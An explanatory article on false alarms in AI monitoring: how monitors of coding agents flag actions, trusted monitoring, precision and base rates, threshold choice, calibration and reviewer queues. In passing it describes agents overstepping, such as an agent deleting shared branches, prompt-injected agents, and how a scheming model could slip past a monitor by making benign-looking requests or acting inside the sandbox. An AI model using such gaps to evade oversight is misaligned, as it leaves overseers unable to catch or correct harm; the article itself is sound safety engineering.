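# False positives in AI monitoring: the tradeoff between safety and useful work

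## What a monitor does and what a false alarm costs

In AI monitoring, one AI model, the monitor, checks the work of another. The monitor scores the other model's outputs and actions for signs of harm and flags the ones that look suspicious. A person then examines the flagged output, a different model redoes the work, or the first model tries again. A flag on harmless work is a false positive, or false alarm, and it wastes time or money, or lowers the quality of the work. A developer can reduce false positives by flagging less, but then more harm gets through.

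Some monitors review the actions of coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a user's computer to carry out programming tasks. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before most commands, and users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since August 2026, new sessions on most subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

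Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the kind of incident this review is meant to stop. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected a group by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. The monitor blocks a command like that before it runs, because nobody can undo the deletion and the user's vague request may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the user did mean the shared branches, the monitor would have the same grounds for blocking the command, but the block would be a false positive.

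The monitor works from the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot argue the monitor into a wrong decision. It also removes the text of files and web pages the agent has read, since an attacker may have planted instructions there. These removals also deprive the monitor of useful context. For example, if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the monitor cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a search or invented it.

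### Why the monitor is often the weaker model

Claude Code's checks run on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, while the agent may run on a stronger model. Cost is part of the reason, because a monitor has to read many actions. Checking work can also be easier than doing it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer, points out that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while finding a fault in a proposed change usually takes a few targeted checks.

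The other reason is trust. Researchers call a model untrusted if it is capable and might act against its developers' or users' intentions, and trusted if they judge it unlikely to do so. The trusted model is usually weaker. When the strongest model available is the one under suspicion, a second copy of it may not be a reliable monitor. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model therefore scores the untrusted model's outputs, and people review the most suspicious ones.

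Using a weaker model as the monitor can also cause false alarms, because a monitor that misreads what the user wants will block things the user asked for. OpenAI runs a counterpart to auto mode for its coding agent Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that more powerful models were better at both recognising risk and working out what the user wanted.

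This is one reason why developers often let a monitor stop work but not approve it. An objection can identify a particular fault for someone to check, whereas the absence of one means only that the monitor found nothing. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on patches (proposed code changes) written by a strong coding agent. They had a model write a test for the behaviour each patch should add, kept the test only if the unpatched code failed it, and then ran it on the patched code. Rejecting a patch that failed was right 82% of the time, while accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time. Part of that gap arises because about three in four of the patches were defective, so any rejection was likely to be right. The stronger argument for not letting a monitor approve work is that a wrong approval puts the defect into use, whereas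 a wrong rejection leads to some repeated work.

GitHub, the code-hosting service, built its AI reviewer, Copilot, on this principle. By default, Copilot comments on a proposed change, but its comments do not count towards the approvals that a project requires before merging. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can now let Copilot's approval count. Auto mode goes further for single actions by running whatever the monitor passes without human review, but by default it still blocks the agent from merging a change that no human has approved.

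### The four outcomes of a check

An action is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or lets it through. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 135.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 90: harm caught | 10: harm missed |
| Harmless (900) | 45: false positives | 855: harmless work passed |

Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 90 out of 135, or two thirds. Precision depends on both the monitor and the base rate, and it falls as harmful actions become rarer.

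Published work uses different names for these quantities. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a "miss rate" (100% minus recall) and a "false alarm rate" (the false positive rate) in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, a test set for monitors. Guo and colleagues use "catch" for recall and "over-rejection" for the false positive rate.

A monitor's refusal rate depends on which actions are counted. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can do little damage, and sends only actions that would reach outside it to the monitor. Trębacz and colleagues report an approval rate of 99.1% for the actions that reached the monitor and 99.93% for all actions. The same refusals are therefore about one in 110 of the monitored actions, or one in 1,400 of all actions. Measuring false alarms also requires deciding which actions were harmless. OpenAI compared its monitor's verdicts with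 users' approvals, but users who approve nearly everything are a lenient standard.

### Moving the threshold

Many monitors produce a suspicion score, and the developer picks a threshold above which an action is flagged. No threshold separates harmful actions from harmless ones perfectly, because their scores overlap. A branch deletion that the user wanted looks much the same to the monitor as one that would be a disaster, so the two get similar scores. A threshold low enough to flag the disastrous deletion also flags the legitimate one, and raising it to avoid that false alarm lets the disastrous one through. The same tradeoff applies to monitors that have no explicit score but can be given stricter or looser instructions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that when guards that check for a user's permission demand more explicit confirmation, they let fewer unauthorised actions through but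 reject more genuine authorisations.

Better engineering can shrink the overlap, but there is a theoretical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any nontrivial definition of danger, no algorithm can block all dangerous programs without also blocking some safe ones.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, separates two things that a single accuracy figure combines: how different sound and flawed work look to the checker, and where the checker draws the line between them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to five language models that judged restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The study kept the recommendations and evidence the same but varied how thorough an account the recommending model appeared to give of its own checking. The judges caught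 at least 99% of the errors throughout. But as the account grew more detailed, the most susceptible judge moved its line, and its false positive rate rose from 58% to 96% with almost no gain in detection.

Claude Code's monitor has two stages. The first is quick and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second is slower and reasons about whatever the first has flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the share missed to 17%. The second stage can only withdraw flags, so it cannot catch a harmful action that the first stage missed. In these tests, it withdrew false flags at a much higher rate than true ones.

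Recall alone is a poor measure of a monitor, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) therefore subtract the false positive rate from recall. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags everything or flags at random scores 0. The subtraction can reverse how two monitors rank. In one comparison by Guo and colleagues, a small reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, caught 70% of defective patches, while the far larger Qwen3-235B caught 28%. But the small model also rejected 75% of the acceptable patches, which made it slightly more likely to reject a good patch than a bad one. The large model rejected 19% of the acceptable patches.

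### Three responses to a flag

A person can review the flagged output. A false flag takes up the reviewer's time and may delay the work. It may also take the place of a true flag, because people can review only a limited number of flags in a given time, known as the review budget. That budget can be very small compared with the volume of work. Anthropic's internal monitoring sends about 50 transcripts a week to human researchers, after a second stage has filtered out false positives, according to the blog rud.is (2026), which summarises Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

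A trusted model can do the work instead, which researchers call deferring to the trusted model. No person has to be available, and the loss from a false flag is the difference in quality between the two models' work. That may be nothing on a simple request, or the whole value of the answer on a task that only the stronger model can manage. Similarly, when a safety classifier flags a user's message to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic by default passes the request to a less capable model. Users who turn off this switch to another model get a pause instead, and can reword the message and try again.

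The untrusted model can also make another attempt. Researchers call this resampling when they simply ask the model for a fresh output. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to find a safer path, so according to Anthropic a false positive leads to a single retry. But if the blocked command was the only sensible way to do the job, the agent takes a detour or gets stuck. Retrying also gives a harmful agent another chance to get past the monitor. Claude Code limits both problems by going back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, though false alarms then take up the user's time again.

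All three responses reduce usefulness, the value of the work completed under monitoring compared with the same model unmonitored. People also switch off a monitor that interrupts them too often. Han and colleagues count this as a failure of the safety measure itself, which seems right. The old permission prompts are an example. Manual approval amounts to a monitor that flags nearly every command, and Anthropic found that by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with the permission checks bypassed.

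### Checks before and after the action

The monitor in auto mode is a blocking check, meaning that the action waits for the verdict. Other monitors read the record afterwards. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) notes that a verdict that arrives after an action has started can guide later reactions but cannot prevent the action. A later check can still lead a company to repair the damage, suspend an account or retrain a model.

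A false alarm from a blocking check interrupts the agent's work, and even a correct pass adds a delay. A false alarm from a check done afterwards leaves the work alone and only requires a second look. Checking afterwards also allows sampling. According to rud.is, Anthropic's internal monitoring covers all of some kinds of traffic and as little as 0.02% of others, which would make no sense for a check meant to stop each harmful action. Checking afterwards also allows searches too large for human reviewers to handle. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a two-stage sweep that flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for closer review.

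A monitor can also take an option between the two and hold back an action's effects. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, argues that a monitor doesn't need to act when an agent proposes something, as long as it acts before the effect becomes irreversible. Claude Code similarly lets the agent edit most files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review those edits later through version control.

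How freely a monitor can flag exchanges also depends on what happens after a flag. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence against misuse in which a first classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. A flag from the first classifier leads to a closer check instead of a refusal, so that classifier can flag more exchanges.

### Four aims of monitoring

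"Harm" has meant several things so far. A monitor may be meant to catch an overeager agent, which tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, as with the deleted branches. This category includes honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a private one. A monitor may also be meant to catch a hijacked agent, which follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file, a technique called prompt injection. Other targets are misuse, where the model follows a user's harmful instructions, and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

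A false positive is a different mistake in each case. With an overeager agent, the monitor flags something the user had authorised. With misuse, it mistakes a harmless request for a malicious one, such as a student's biology question for a would-be poisoner's. A misaligned model might disguise its actions as ordinary work, which makes harmful and harmless actions harder to tell apart, so catching the same share of harmful actions produces more false alarms.

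Most public figures cover overeager agents, hijacked agents and misuse by users. Anthropic tuned Claude Code's monitor to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of them. When it described the system, it said that it did not see misaligned models in practice. Trębacz and colleagues report recall of 90.3% on synthetic cases of overeagerness and 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections. They add that nobody should treat the system as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent, because such a model could make a request that looks benign or act inside the sandbox, where the monitor never checks. For monitoring aimed at misaligned models, one of the few public numbers is the 50 or so transcripts a week in Anthropic's internal review, which is the size of the queue and not a count of false flags.

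## How rare harm and limited review set the threshold

In the earlier table, one agent action in ten was harmful, and two thirds of the monitor's flags were correct. Harmful actions are probably much rarer in real deployments. A company's agents might produce 100,000 outputs a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, close to the figures in the table, would flag 8 of the harmful outputs and about 5,000 of the harmless ones, so only about one flag in 630 would be correct.

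### The precision formula

Let p be the base rate, t the recall and f the false positive rate. An output is harmful with probability p, and the monitor flags a share t of harmful outputs, so the share of all outputs that are both harmful and flagged is pt. By the same reasoning, the share that are harmless and flagged is (1 − p)f. The two shares together make up all the flags, and precision is the harmful part of the total:

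precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.0001, t = 0.8 and f = 0.05, flagged harmful cases make up 0.00008 of all cases and flagged harmless cases make up 0.049995, so precision is 0.16%.

The formula is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do. The base-rate fallacy is judging the test result without considering how rare the disease is.

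Axelsson studied software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and precision would be about 2%. Recall mattered much less. With the false positive rate at 1 in 100,000, cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowered precision only from 66% to 58%.

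The company's monitor shows the same imbalance. Perfect recall would raise its precision from 0.16% to 0.20%, while halving the false positive rate would double its precision to 0.32%. The formula also applies to human checkers. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) calculates that its auditors would have a precision of 1.6% if 1% of assignments were sabotaged.

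Because harmful outputs are rare, the monitor's passes also look more impressive than they are. An output that the monitor passes is harmless 99.998% of the time, but 99.99% of outputs would be harmless without any monitor.

### Spending 200 reviews

Suppose the company's staff can examine 200 flagged outputs a day. If they pick them at random from the day's 5,000 or so flags, they will find about one harmful output every three days on average. The monitor flags 80% of harmful outputs, but staff see only about 3% of all harmful outputs.

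The company can instead raise the threshold until the monitor flags only 200 outputs a day. Nearly all of these will be harmless, so the review budget effectively sets the false positive rate at about 0.2%. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) likewise measure recall at a fixed false positive rate, reasoning that developers choose a threshold to suit their review capacity rather than to reach a particular precision.

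Recall at a false positive rate of 0.2% depends on how the scores are distributed. A common simple model gives harmless outputs a normal distribution of scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful outputs the same distribution shifted upwards. The original threshold, with a false positive rate of 5%, is then 1.64. Recall of 80% at that threshold puts the harmful mean about 0.84 higher, at 2.49. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.2% raises the threshold to 2.88, which is 0.39 above the harmful mean. About 35% of harmful outputs score above the new threshold, so the monitor now flags 3 or 4 of the 10, and people see all the ones it flags.

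Raising the threshold has cut the monitor's recall by more than half and made the system as a whole about eleven times better at finding harm. The same model gives the results for other review budgets:

| Reviews a day | False positive rate | Harmful outputs found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% | 2.1 | 4.1% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 3.5 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| 5,008 | 5% | 8.0 | 0.16% |

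Returns diminish quickly, with twenty-five times as many reviews finding a little over twice as much harm. The review budget also has to grow with the traffic, because if the agents' output doubled and the number of reviewers stayed the same, recall would fall from 35% to 27%.

These numbers assume a normal distribution, and a strict threshold depends on the far end of that distribution, where the assumption is least reliable. Two monitors that both have 80% recall at a 5% false positive rate can differ widely at 0.2%, so a developer has to measure recall at the threshold it will use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly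 chosen harmless prompt. Some detectors in the study did well on this measure but missed most attacks of a particular family at a strict threshold.

### Why the highest likelihood ratios come first

Raising the threshold reserves the 200 reviews for the outputs with the highest scores. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) answered, in general form, the question of whether any other choice of 200 could do better. They looked for rules that would not be wrong too often in the long run, and gave up on knowing whether each separate hypothesis was true. A monitor's threshold is such a rule. The hypothesis is that an output is harmless, and the monitor rejects it by flagging the output.

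The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, such as a score of 3, is the probability of seeing it if the output is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the output is harmless. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a rule that flags every output whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff has recall at least as high as any other rule with the same false positive rate.

The proof compares that rule with any other rule that has the same false positive rate. In the example, a score at the 200-a-day threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 59, so the rule flags every output with a ratio above 59. The other rule must leave out some of these outputs and flag others from below the cutoff instead. If the outputs it leaves out make up 0.05% of all harmless outputs, the ones it adds must also make up 0.05%. The omitted outputs have ratios above 59, so they include more than 59 × 0.05%, or about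 3%, of all harmful outputs, while the added outputs include less than that. The other rule therefore has lower recall, and the same reasoning applies to an exchange of any size.

The lemma holds the false positive rate fixed, whereas the company limits all flags, true and false, but ranking outputs by likelihood ratio is still best. The odds that an output is harmful equal its likelihood ratio multiplied by p/(1 − p), so the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios are also the most likely to be harmful, and reviewing the top 200 finds the most harm on average. The two rankings can differ if the base rate varies between groups of outputs. An output with a likelihood ratio of 20 from a group where one in 1,000 is harmful has a 2% chance of being harmful. The company should review it before an output with a ratio of 60 from a group where one in 10,000 is harmful, which has only a 0.6% chance.

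In the normal model, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so a plain threshold on the score is the best rule. This may not be true of a real monitor. If scores were more spread out for harmful outputs than for harmless ones, an unusually low score could also be suspicious. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applies the lemma to monitors that block an agent's actions and points out that no combination or wrapper can beat the likelihood ratio rule if it uses the same information.

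The lemma gives all misses equal weight, so a deleted customer database counts the same as a deleted temporary file. A company that can estimate severity should rank outputs by expected harm instead. The lemma also compares harmless outputs with only one specified kind of harm. Neyman and Pearson showed that when there are several alternatives, the best rule for one may not be the best for another. For example, the evidence that reveals a hijacked agent may not reveal an overeager one. The company then has to decide how to divide its 200 reviews between the two risks, because the lemma doesn't determine that split.

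### Thresholds set by costs

The company could also start from what each kind of mistake costs. It would flag an output when the expected cost of letting it through exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, which means flagging whenever

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − p)/p

Statisticians call this approach cost-sensitive learning. In the Neyman-Pearson paradigm, they instead fix one error rate and minimise the other. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) discusses both alongside a third aim, minimising the total number of errors. That aim would be useless here because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which puts the cutoff at 9,999. In the normal model, the monitor would then flag something only about once every nine days, yet still classify about 99.99% of all outputs correctly.

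A fixed review budget implies a ratio of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody chose that ratio. The odds against an output being harmful are 9,999 to 1, and the likelihood ratio at the 200-a-day threshold is 59. Dividing 9,999 by 59 gives about 170, so 200 reviews a day is the right number only if a miss is about 170 times as bad as a false alarm. If examining a harmless output takes $5 of a reviewer's time, a miss would have to cost about $850.

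With any other cost ratio, the two rules disagree. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the cost rule sets the cutoff at about 1, and the monitor flags about 10,700 outputs a day. People can review only 200 of them, so the company must either hire more reviewers or accept missing harm that is worth paying to find. If a miss costs only 50 times as much, the cost rule flags about 39 outputs a day. If the company still reviewed 200, 161 of those reviews would not be worth the reviewers' time.

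The rules also react differently when harm becomes more common. Suppose an attack campaign raises the number of harmful outputs from 10 to 100 a day, and a miss is still treated as 170 times as bad as a false alarm. The cost rule lowers its cutoff tenfold and flags about 2,600 outputs. The budget rule still flags 200, and its threshold rises slightly because more of those 200 are harmful. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives a similar case. When the class to be detected becomes twice as common as the other, the threshold that minimises total errors drops to 0.65 and produces a false positive rate of 25.7%, while the threshold for a 5% false positive rate stays at 1.65.

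In principle the cost rule is better, since it accounts for what the company cares about, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, notes the same problem in medical screening. It is hard to put a precise cost on some consequences, such as anxiety and pain, so doctors fix the accuracy for one group of patients and maximise it for the other. Neyman and Pearson likewise left the balance between the two errors to the investigator. They recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction, the answer to which depends on the punishment and on the danger of releasing the guilty.

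The cost rule also requires accurate probabilities, while the budget rule only requires the monitor to rank outputs correctly. If a monitor reports a 2% chance of harm when the true chance is 0.2%, and exaggerates every other output in the same way, the 200 highest scores still belong to the same outputs. The cost rule would flag far too many outputs if it used those inflated numbers. It is therefore sensible for most companies to set the threshold by review capacity and use rough costs to check whether that capacity is right. In the example, another 100 reviews a day would find about one more harmful output every two days, and managers can judge whether that is worth the wages.

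### The option to refer a case

So far the monitor could only flag an action or pass it. A monitor that can block actions can pass an action, block it outright or refer it to a person. The standard analysis goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerned pattern recognition systems that may "reject" a case, meaning that they decline to classify it. Chow derived the best rule for declining and showed how the error rate falls as the system declines more often. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the model as one that assigns a penalty to each error and to declining, and minimises the expected total.

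Suppose that reviewers make no mistakes, and that we assign a loss of 1 unit to each review, 170 to each harmful action missed and 10 to each harmless action blocked. Expected loss is then lowest if the monitor passes actions with a chance of harm below 1 in 170, blocks those with a chance above 9 in 10, and sends the rest to a reviewer.

When harm is rare, almost every action the monitor suspects falls between the thresholds for allowing it and for blocking it without review. A 90% chance of harm requires a likelihood ratio of about 90,000, and in the normal model only one harmful output in about 2,400 reaches it. With 10 harmful outputs a day, blocking one without review would be justified about once every eight months. If a wrong block is less of a burden than a review, for instance because the agent finds another way to do the job, the monitor should not use review at all and should block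 on much weaker evidence.

Like the cost rule, Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports a better tradeoff from setting a separate threshold for each class.

### Holding false alarms to a target

When people review outputs afterwards, the company can wait until the end of the day and select the 200 with the highest scores. But a monitor that blocks actions needs a threshold in advance. Developers usually set it by calibration, which means running the monitor on outputs known to be harmless and choosing a threshold based on their scores. This requires no examples of harm and works at any base rate, because the false positive rate depends only on harmless outputs.

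Suppose the target false positive rate is 0.2%, and the threshold is set so that 20 of 10,000 harmless outputs exceed it. The true rate is about as likely to be above the target as below it, because another sample of 10,000 would give a slightly different threshold. Tong, Feng and Li confirmed this by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). They set a threshold on each of 1,000 simulated data sets, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 5%, and only about half of the thresholds met the target.

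Their remedy is to leave a margin and to calculate exactly how large it must be. The developer sorts the scores of n harmless outputs that played no part in training the monitor, and sets the threshold at the kth lowest. The probability that the true false positive rate exceeds a target α is then at most

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. This is the probability that at least k of the n outputs fall below the score that exactly a share α of harmless outputs exceed. The developer picks the smallest k that brings the sum below an acceptable risk of failure, δ.

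For a target of 0.2% and a 5% risk of failure, only 12 of 10,000 calibration outputs can exceed the threshold, instead of 20. This margin lowers recall from 35% to about 30% in the normal model. A larger sample needs a smaller margin, and with 100,000 outputs the observed rate can be nearly 0.18%. If the sample has fewer than log δ / log(1 − α) outputs, where α is the target and δ is the risk of failure, even its highest score is not a safe threshold. At a 5% risk of failure, this minimum is 59 outputs for a 5% target and about 1,500 for a 0.2% target.

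A developer can lose less recall by accepting a weaker guarantee on false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares thresholds that keep false alarms within the target with high probability and thresholds that do so on average over possible calibration samples. The average version requires that (false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) not exceed the target, where n is the number of calibration outputs. With 10,000 outputs, it allows 19 false alarms. In the paper's tests on harmful conversations, both versions kept false alarms within the target. Neither guarantees any recall, which depends on how well the scores separate harmful from harmless outputs.

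All of these bounds assume that the calibration outputs come from the same distribution as the harmless outputs the monitor will check in use. Tong and colleagues require independent draws from that distribution, while Schirmer and colleagues require only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration and deployment examples carries no information. Either condition fails if the developer calibrates on tidy examples and deploys the monitor on messy ones. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector's actual rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it monitored. If the company's false positive rate rose to five times its target, the queue would grow from 200 flags to about 1,000, and reviewers would again have to pick a fraction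 of them at random.

The natural solution is to calibrate the threshold on the company's own recent traffic. Harmful outputs are so rare that nobody has to find them first, since they would account for only 3 or 4 of the top 200 scores in a day's traffic. The threshold still needs regular updates because users and agents change their habits, and the monitor itself can cause such changes. Ray shows that when blocking an action changes what the agent does next, scores collected without blocking may not reflect the true tradeoff between false alarms and misses.

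Some monitors cannot reach a strict target because their scores are too coarse. If a monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 3% of harmless outputs, no threshold yields a false positive rate between zero and 3%. Pramod and colleagues built one monitor that gave its maximum score to about a quarter of harmless transcripts, so it had no usable threshold even for a target of 10%. The company's monitor would have to give its top score to no more than one harmless output in 500.

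### How much better a monitor would have to be

It is tempting to think that all this describes a mediocre monitor, and that a better one would make the problem go away. The precision formula shows how much better it would have to be. Rearranged, it gives the likelihood ratio that a flag needs, meaning recall divided by the false positive rate, for a chosen precision:

t/f = precision/(1 − precision) × (1 − p)/p

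Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses this relation to examine the tools that American courts consult on whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of 32 to be right half the time, and published evaluations put the tools at about 2 to 6. The relation holds for any checker, including a human one. For base rates more typical of rare harm, the requirements are much higher:

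| Base rate | 10% precision | 50% precision | 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 99 | 891 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 | 8,991 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 | 9,999 | 89,991 |

The company's monitor has a likelihood ratio of 16 at its original threshold and about 176 at the stricter one. The rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's two-stage monitor give a ratio of about 200. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with that ratio would have a precision of 2%. For half its flags to be right at the same rate of harm and 80% recall, the company's monitor would need a false positive rate of one in 12,500, about 600 times lower than its original 5%.

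Rescaling the scores does not make them better at separating harmful outputs from harmless ones. Pollanen proves that any adjustment that keeps the outputs in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged. A developer can still make the scores suitable for a cost rule by adjusting them so that, for example, 2% of the outputs scored at 2% are harmful.

The objection is right, however, about how much harm people find. Suppose engineers cut the false positive rate at 80% recall from 5% to 0.5%. With 200 reviews a day, the company would then find about 7 of the 10 harmful outputs instead of 3 or 4, but about 193 of the reviews would still go to harmless work. As long as reviewers do all 200 reviews, precision cannot exceed 5%, since there are only 10 harmful outputs. Low precision is therefore a poor reason to reject a monitor if the company can afford the reviews and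 the harm is serious. It matters mainly when the response to a flag is expensive or when reviewers stop paying attention.

Adding a second monitor can raise the likelihood ratio faster than improving the first. If two monitors each had 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and their mistakes were unrelated, requiring both to flag would leave 6.4 true alarms and 250 false ones a day. That is far better than raising the threshold on either monitor alone. But their mistakes are likely to overlap, because two models will often flag the same legitimate command. The gain is greatest when the second monitor has information that the first lacks.

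The share of flags that are correct also depends on which harm the company is looking for. If one action in 100 were overeager, a monitor with Claude Code's measured rates would be correct in about two thirds of its flags. Deliberate sabotage might be thousands of times rarer, in which case almost all of the same monitor's flags would be false.

A company can raise the base rate by monitoring only the actions that could do damage, as Codex does with its sandbox. If it could rule out 90,000 of the 100,000 outputs as harmless, one in 1,000 of the rest would be harmful, and the likelihood ratio needed for 50% precision would fall from about 10,000 to 1,000. Excluding these outputs improves the monitor's precision only to the extent that it removes false alarms. If the monitor would have passed all 90,000, the same 5,000 false alarms come from 10,000 outputs instead of 100,000, and precision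 stays at 0.16%.

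## Calculating the work lost to each response

A monitor's threshold determines how many harmless outputs it flags, and the response to a flag determines how much each false positive costs. Suppose a company's coding agents finish 1,000 tasks a day, all of them harmless and each worth $20. The monitor checks every finished task once and has a false positive rate of 5%, so it flags 50 of them. If dealing with those flags costs $400, usefulness falls to 98%, because $400 is 2% of the $20,000 the work would be worth without a monitor. The dollar figures here are assumptions, and the results are calculated rather than measured.

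### Human review

If people review every flag, the daily cost is

number of flags × (r + D × c)

where r is the cost of the reviewer's time for one flag, D is the number of hours until the reviewer decides, and c is the hourly cost of holding up everything that waits for the decision. If a review takes ten minutes and costs $5, the 50 reviews cost $250 a day, or 1.25% of the value of the work. The delay costs nothing if people review the work after it is already in use. It can cost a lot if other tasks build on the flagged one, since they all have to wait too.

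The length of the delay depends on how busy the reviewers are. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model the human review of AI output as a queue, in which work arrives at random times and a team with a fixed capacity deals with it. The average wait before a review starts is

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × s

Here s is the average length of a review, and ρ is the share of the team's time that reviews take up. The middle term measures how much reviews vary in length: v is 0 if they all take the same time, and 1 in a common model of random durations. One reviewer can do 48 ten-minute reviews in an eight-hour day. With v = 1, the waits in working time are:

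| Flags a day | Share of reviewer's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 36 | 75% | 30 minutes |
| 44 | 92% | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 47 | 98% | 7 hours 50 minutes |
| 50 | 104% | grows without limit |

Suppose five tasks wait on each flagged one, and an hour's delay costs $1 per task. With 24 flags a day, the delay adds $1.67 to the $5 cost of each review. With 47 flags a day, it adds $40, so waiting accounts for $40 of the $45 cost of a false alarm.

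The company in the example has 50 flags a day, too many for its one reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review large volumes of AI output, calculates the backlog by adding each period's new review work to the existing backlog and subtracting the work that reviewers can do. The company's flags need 500 minutes of review a day and its reviewer has 480, so the backlog grows by 20 minutes a day, which may go unnoticed for weeks. If the agents' output doubled, the backlog would grow by 520 minutes a day, and after ten working days a new flag would wait almost eleven more for review.

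A monitor that blocks work therefore needs reviewers with time to spare. If a company can review 200 flags a day and sets a fixed threshold that produces 200 a day on average, its reviewers have no slack, because they can't save unused time from quiet days for busy ones. Reviewers who check finished work avoid this problem by taking the day's 200 highest scores. Large teams can run closer to capacity than small ones. By the formula, quadrupling both the flags and the review capacity cuts the wait to a quarter.

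When the queue is too long, the company can raise the threshold, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes for systems that refer uncertain cases to experts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. If the company does none of these, reviewers may check fewer outputs and spend less time on each. This is the rational response to congestion in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, because every minute spent on one output delays all the others.

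### Deferring to the trusted model

If a trusted model redoes the flagged work, the loss is

loss = f × average value gap on flagged tasks

where f is the false positive rate and the gap is the difference in value between the two models' work, as a share of the average task's value. If the trusted model's work is worth 60% as much, the gap is 40%, and a 5% false positive rate costs 5% × 40% = 2% of the value. For the company, that is $400 a day. The cost of running the trusted model is extra, but it is usually small.

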